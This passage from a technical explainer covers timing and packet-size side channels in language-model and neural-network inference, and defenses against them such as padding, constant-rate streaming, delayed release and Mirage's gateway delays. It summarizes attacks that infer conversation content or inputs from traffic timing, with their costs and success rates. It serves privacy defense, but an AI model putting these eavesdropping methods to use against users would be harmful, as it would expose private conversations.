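| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% |

Sending tokens in groups of about four didn't protect Qwen's users. The attack was less successful on the services with larger groups, but it was least successful on Nova Pro, which sent tokens one at a time, so group size can't fully explain the differences.

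McDonald and Bar Or also simulated grouping tokens on services that normally send them one at a time. Groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. GPT-4o mini's score, however, fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, for reasons they could not identify.

In the extreme case, the server sends the whole answer at once. This removes the speculation pattern completely but leaves the total size and total time, which the attacks on answer length exploit. The added delay is small for a one-sentence reply, but with a long reply the user sees nothing until the model has finished.

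### Spreading tokens out

With packet splitting, the server instead puts each token in its own packet and spreads the packets evenly over the time until the next cycle ends. This removes the bursts, but five packets in 36 milliseconds still look different from one. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of packets per cycle and carrying the excess over. They did not test this defense.

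In the earlier example, the six cycles of the clinic's reply yielded 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 5 tokens. With a limit of two packets per cycle, the server would send exactly two in every interval, because tokens held back from the easy opening would cover the difficult surname. The pattern would disappear, and the answer would finish two intervals, or 72 milliseconds, later.

At an average of 2.77 tokens per cycle, a limit of two would delay the end of a longer, 200-token answer by about a second. A higher limit would reduce the delay, but the queue of waiting tokens would run out during hard passages and the gaps would reappear. The server could fill those gaps with empty packets, which would turn packet splitting into constant-rate sending.

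### One packet at every interval

Carlini and Nasr propose a constant-rate defense in which the server sends one token at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and keeps the rest for later.

Suppose the clinic's server sends a packet every 10 milliseconds. The 16 tokens leave in 26 packets, 10 of them empty, so the number of packets rises by 63%. The last token leaves after 260 milliseconds, compared with 216 without the defense. An eavesdropper sees 26 identical packets at equal intervals and can't tell from them where the surname was.

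Carlini and Nasr estimated the cost from the delays in GPT-4o's answers in several languages:

| Interval | Extra bandwidth | Added delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 50–300% | Almost none |
| 80 milliseconds | Less than 10% | 4–13 milliseconds |

The 80-millisecond setting delivers only 12.5 tokens per second, which is too slow for a fast model. A model that writes 80 tokens per second would finish a 200-token answer in 2.5 seconds, but the user would wait 16 seconds to receive all of it. A faster service needs a shorter interval or room for several tokens in each packet. With drafts of four tokens and cycles of 36 milliseconds, for example, a server could send one packet per cycle with room for five tokens. No token would have to wait for a later packet unless a cycle finished late.

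The packets must also be equal in size. If empty messages were shorter than real ones, an eavesdropper could see which intervals had no token ready and reconstruct the timing pattern. Carlini and Nasr's attack on Claude 3 showed that packet sizes can easily reveal the number of tokens. Their bandwidth figures seem to count only the empty messages, so padding would use more bandwidth than they report.

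A formula shows why a defense needs to control both sizes and times. If S is the secret, Z the packet sizes and T the arrival times, the total leak is

I(S; Z, T) = I(S; Z) + I(S; T | Z).

Fixed padding makes the first term zero, but the second term then equals everything that timing alone reveals. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) uses this breakdown of leakage to analyze defenses. It does not claim that every defense of a single feature must fail, since the remaining features may reveal little.

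Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic from teams of AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. Without any information about sizes, a classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing 54% to 59% of the time. With sizes, it was right about 85% of the time. Much of the timing signal could come from the pauses between calls. To hide those, the server would have to keep sending at a constant rate between answers as well as during them.

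### Where the stream starts and stops

If a server stops sending when the answer ends, an attacker can count the packets to tell how long the answer took. A slow schedule can even make the answer's length easier to measure, because when tokens are always waiting to be sent, the number of packets equals the number of tokens. The attacker then gets an exact count instead of estimating it from the response time.

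To hide the length of an answer, the server has to keep sending empty packets after the last token. It could stop at one of a few standard lengths, such as 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 packets. An answer that needs 200 packets would then use 256. With five possible lengths, an observer learns at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, from the length. The user wouldn't have to wait for the extra packets, because the application can show that the answer is complete as soon as the last real token arrives.

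A server that begins constant-rate sending only when the first token is ready still reveals the length of the pause before it, which may include hidden reasoning. Sending empty packets as soon as the request arrives would hide the pause, but eight minutes of reasoning would require 48,000 of them at 10-millisecond intervals, or about 14 megabytes at 300 bytes each. An 80-millisecond interval would reduce this to less than 2 megabytes.

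*Mirage* warns against delaying only the first token of a streamed answer, because the model keeps generating tokens while the server holds the first one back. It also found that lower-overhead defenses, which imitate the usual spread of response times, left differences among the slowest responses that an attacker could exploit.

### Why so few services use strong defenses

Zhang and colleagues distinguish active defenses, where a company deliberately pads or rearranges its traffic, from passive ones, where a service happens to send several tokens together. They found active defenses mostly on the largest companies' own chat websites, while passive grouping was common on APIs.

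One explanation for the rarity of active defenses is that the streaming format is hard to change. Popular software for building chatbots doesn't support padding, and other programs may fail if a message contains an unexpected field. Cloudflare's experience suggests that these failures are manageable, at least when only one field is added. Passive grouping is limited because large groups make the text appear in jumps.

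In NetEcho's simulations, padding hid the token lengths but not the token counts. Padding would therefore help much more on GPT-4o, where the counts revealed almost nothing, than on DeepSeek.

The defense also has to cover the connection to the user, so a chatbot company's own server has to apply it even if its model provider already does.

### Attackers who adapt

A defense can look stronger than it is if the attacker has trained only on unprotected traffic. In Wei and colleagues' tests, padding of up to six bytes, with a standard deviation of two, cut their classifier's accuracy on LADE from 65.6% to 25.6%. That is a large drop for so little noise, but they do not make clear whether the classifier was trained on padded examples. An attacker who trained on many padded traces might recover some of the lost accuracy.

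McDonald and Bar Or's padding test is more convincing here, because they collected new padded traffic and appear to have trained the classifier on it. They tested injection and groups of five by altering recordings of ordinary traffic, so those tests don't show how a live server with these defenses would behave.

Rewording prompts may also be a weaker defense than test results suggest. Pouryousef and colleagues found that adding instructions around a user's prompt reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. But the classifier was trained on the original prompts, and an attacker who knew about the added instructions could collect new examples to train on.

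Research on website fingerprinting suggests how much attackers can gain by adapting to a defense. Lantern, which develops software for evading internet censorship, summarizes a 2026 study of defenses that combine padding with deliberate delays. With a standard amount of training, the defenses cut one attack's accuracy from 89.0% to 10.2%. With unlimited training data, the attack reached 29.2% on defended traffic, compared with 92.7% on undefended traffic. The defenses nearly doubled bandwidth use and increased delays by 68%.

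Extra training should matter much less against constant-rate sending. If every packet has the same size and leaves on schedule, the classifier can learn only from when the stream starts and ends. Carlini and Nasr say that this defense would stop their attacks completely, but they report only its overhead and no new attack on the protected traffic. The defense's strength depends on how closely a real server keeps to the schedule. If packets left slightly late whenever the model had more computation to do, the timing leak would return in a weaker form.

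## Can inference be made to take the same time for every input?

Yes, but every user then waits as long as the slowest input takes. A server can avoid wasting computing time by finishing early and holding the result, which hides the timing difference from anyone watching the network but not always from a program on the same machine. To shorten the wait, a server can release results at a few fixed times or protect only some requests, but both approaches still leak some timing information.

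### How cryptographers remove timing leaks

If a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, it takes longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker can use this to work out the password from left to right. A constant-time version always compares every character. More generally, constant-time programming means executing the same instructions whatever the secret is.

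Cryptographers need code to take the same time for every input because timing attacks can defeat sound ciphers. *Eliminating Timing Side-Channels* (2015), a tutorial, includes two attacks that worked without breaking the underlying mathematics. One recovered the key of Linux's disk encryption in 65 milliseconds, and the other recovered an average of 96.7% of the bits of a private key from a single signature or decryption.

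Comparing a few more characters takes almost no extra time, but making AI inference constant-time adds back all the work that the speedup saved. An early-exit network would have to run every layer on every image. Kalyanapu and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model that normally uses 2 of its 16 experts. To hide which experts it uses from a program on the same machine, the model would have to run all 16, which could take up to eight times as long.

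The problem is even worse for speculative decoding. In the earlier example, a server that always allowed enough time for every draft to fail would need 7.2 seconds for 200 tokens, compared with 6.0 seconds without speculation, so it would be faster not to speculate.

### When the worst case takes hours

The worst case can also be far slower than the typical one. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) examines YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in pictures. Its neural network takes the same time for every picture of a given size, but it often draws several overlapping boxes around one object. A second step keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until every box has been kept or deleted. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the number of objects times the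 number of boxes.

An attacker can isolate the time this second step takes by sending all-black pictures, which contain no objects, and subtracting their times from those of other pictures. The remainder indicates how confident the network was, because confident predictions produce more boxes. Biton and colleagues used this to hide objects from the detector with smaller alterations than they could find from its answers alone.

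Biton and colleagues considered making the second step take constant time, but found that its worst case can run for many minutes or even hours, which is too slow for a system that has to react immediately. Limiting the number of boxes would shorten the worst case but might lose objects in crowded scenes. They instead point to newer detectors that don't need this step. The same reasoning favors speedups such as quantization and distillation, which add no timing differences between inputs.

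### Finishing early and answering late

A server can make a fast reply look slow by stopping at the early exit and holding the answer. Meanwhile, it can use the processor for another request. The user still waits, but the operator still saves computation.

Suppose 60% of inputs exit a network at 10 milliseconds, 30% at 20 and 10% at 30. The table compares the possible policies. Its upper limits on how much a reply's timing can reveal come from the entropy formula given earlier.

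| Policy | Average wait | Average computing time | Most that timing reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | 15 ms | 15 ms | 1.30 bits |
| Release at 10 or 30 ms | 18 ms | 15 ms | 0.97 bits |
| Release at 20 or 30 ms | 21 ms | 15 ms | 0.47 bits |
| Release everything at 30 ms | 30 ms | 15 ms | 0 bits |
| Run every layer | 30 ms | 30 ms | 0 bits |

The last two policies look identical from the network, but a processor that handles one input at a time could serve 67 requests per second with late release and only 33 if it ran every layer.

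Bucketing means releasing results only at a few fixed times. With buckets at 20 and 30 milliseconds, the user waits 6 milliseconds longer on average than with no protection, and the maximum leak falls by almost two thirds. But the 10% of inputs that take the last exit are still the only ones with results released at 30 milliseconds, so they get no protection.

Small leaks add up when an attacker can time many different inputs that depend on the same secret. Brumley and Boneh's attack on a web server, for example, combined over a million timing measurements. Bucketing also fails if a busy server misses a release time, because the server then sends the reply whenever it is ready.

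### Predicting the release time

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more general method, in which a mitigator delays a system's outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information. The operator can choose any limit, but a lower one makes the system slower. The mitigator doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so in principle it could wrap an early-exit network as easily as a web server.

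The mitigator uses past behavior to predict when outputs will be ready, then holds each output until its predicted time. As a simplified example, suppose a server with the three exits above starts by sending every reply after 20 milliseconds. The first time a result isn't ready by then, the server switches permanently to 30 milliseconds. Over 1,000 requests, an observer can learn only whether and when the switch happened. There are 1,001 possibilities, so the total leak is at most 10 bits. Over the same requests, two fixed buckets could leak up to 470 bits, and immediate release up to 1,300.

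One input in ten takes the last exit here, so the switch would come after about ten requests, and almost everyone would wait 30 milliseconds. Prediction saves much more time when slow inputs are rare.

*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends the method to services with many clients and lets the prediction depend on any public information. An image service could therefore schedule faster replies for smaller files, since an eavesdropper can already see the size of the upload.

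### Mirage delays the whole stream

*Mirage* applies late release to language models, but it addresses the leak from prompt caching, in which a server reuses saved work when two prompts begin the same way. An attacker can guess how a private prompt continues and use the response time to check each guess.

Mirage leaves the model running at full speed and delays tokens at the gateway, the software that passes replies to users. It counts the different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive beginning. By default, it allows one, and a second soon afterward triggers a lockdown, in which the gateway holds the first token until a target time that about 97% of requests without saved work would meet. It delays every later token by the same amount.

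On a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut one attack's success rate at recovering a hidden token from 92.4% to 0.2%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary first request still got its first token after 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 milliseconds for a request under lockdown. At high load, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one that kept each user's saved work separate.

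The security proof uses the "largest gap" from the distinguishing game. If the first-token times with and without saved work differ by a gap of at most δ, one request under lockdown reveals at most δ bits. With R independent repeats, the gap can grow to

1 − (1 − δ)ᴿ.

The target time largely determines δ. A reply that arrives after the target probably did not use saved work, so a 97% target allows a δ of about 0.03, plus any error in estimating the target and the chance that a reply that did use saved work is also late.

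The paper estimates that δ is about 0.06, based on a test on its smallest model. If that were the gap for a single request, the formula would allow a gap of 0.71 after 20 repeats, enough to win the game 85% of the time. But the test combined 20 timings per guess, so the gap for one request is probably smaller. The proof also assumes a value for δ that experiments can only estimate, and a better classifier might find a larger gap.

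Much of this would carry over to early exit. A gateway could hold each classification until nearly all inputs that take the last exit would have finished, and the same bound would limit what one reply reveals about the exit. The lockdown rule would not help against an eavesdropper, though, because it detects attackers who send many guesses, and an eavesdropper sends nothing. The gateway would therefore have to delay every reply. In Mirage's test, always delaying sensitive requests raised the wait on an ordinary first visit from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

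Speculative decoding breaks a more basic part of the argument. Mirage adds the same delay to every token, so the gaps between tokens stay as they were:

eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁ = aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁,

where aᵢ is the time token i reaches the gateway and eᵢ is the time it leaves. The proof assumes that these gaps reveal nothing more about the secret once the attacker knows the first token's time. That is reasonable when the secret is whether the server had saved work, because the same text follows either way. With speculative decoding, the gaps are the leak. The speculation pattern would pass through the gateway unchanged, so a service would need constant-rate sending instead.

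### Equal times can hide unequal work

An attacker on the same machine may be able to detect an early exit even when inputs that exit early take as long as those that don't. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a six-layer image classifier with an exit after the second layer. The usual defense fills the time saved by an early exit with instructions that do nothing. Those instructions don't use the processor's matrix unit, so the unit begins to power down, which may reveal the exit.

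As in the earlier test on a Transformer, the attacker detects this by timing their own matrix operation. In 20,000 trials, the attacker could tell with 99.72% accuracy whether the classifier had exited early.

The attacker needs to run a program on the same processor core as the model, but doesn't need administrator rights or the model's answers. The attack is most realistic where several customers share a processor, or where the host is the attacker. Kalyanapu and colleagues saw the same power effect from outside an Intel enclave, so holding every reply inside the enclave might not hide the exit from a malicious host.

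They measured the cost of several fixes:

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the matrix unit fully on | Up to 12% | None |
| Keep it powered down between operations | None | 35% |
| Reset it when the core changes programs, fewer than 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset it when the core changes programs, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Resetting has the lowest overhead of the options on a server that seldom switches between programs. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that removes the largest delays, but Kalyanapu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attackers on the same machine can still use the smaller delays to infer training data.

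### Protecting only sensitive requests

Because protection slows replies, a service might turn off speculative decoding only for sensitive conversations. This would remove the speculation pattern, but in the earlier example a 200-token answer would take 6.0 seconds instead of 2.6 at an acceptance rate of 0.7. Packet sizes could still reveal word lengths, and the total time would still reveal the answer's length. No published experiment appears to have tested this defense.

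The main weakness of turning off speculative decoding only for sensitive conversations is that an eavesdropper can see when it is off. If a service that normally sends tokens in bursts sends a long answer strictly one token at a time, that shows the conversation was treated as sensitive.

Suppose 5% of conversations are sensitive, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. About 49% of the conversations without speculation would then be sensitive, compared with 5% overall, so the defense itself would give an eavesdropper information. The sensitive conversations that the classifier missed would get no protection. A perfect classifier would miss none, but the eavesdropper would then learn that every conversation without speculation was sensitive, though not what it was about.

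The service could weaken this signal by also turning speculation off for some ordinary conversations. If it turned it off for all the sensitive conversations and a random 20% of the rest, only 21% of the conversations without speculation would be sensitive, but the ordinary ones among them would be slower.

A better rule doesn't depend on what the user writes. A medical chatbot could leave speculation off for everyone. The slower pace would then reveal only that someone was using the chatbot, which the network address may already show. Mirage recommends a similar default, where a provider treats a whole service or class of documents as sensitive instead of relying on a scan of each request. Mirage's lockdown is easy to notice, but it depends on how many different guesses arrive, not on whether any of them is right.

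Wei and colleagues recommend restricting a retrieval drafter to public text. This protects only the people whose text would otherwise be in the drafter's collection. It doesn't hide the user's own conversation, because the target model still accepts or rejects each draft according to the answer it is generating.

### Choosing exits for privacy

An operator can also reduce an early-exit network's leak by changing which inputs exit early. Suppose benign and malignant moles are equally common, and 80% of the benign ones and 40% of the malignant ones exit early. Two thirds of the fast replies would be for benign moles. If the operator adjusted the thresholds so that 60% of each kind exited early, the average speed would stay the same, and a fast reply would no longer make either diagnosis more likely.

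Kannan and colleagues' per-class thresholds work this way, but they balance only the categories that the network predicts. Akinsanya and Brennan note that an attacker may want to learn any property of the input, including its resolution or whether the network misclassified it. A network with balanced exits for benign and malignant moles could still send older patients' pictures through the late exit more often. The operator would have to measure the exit rates for each property worth protecting, whereas releasing every reply after the same delay hides all of these properties from anyone timing replies over the network.
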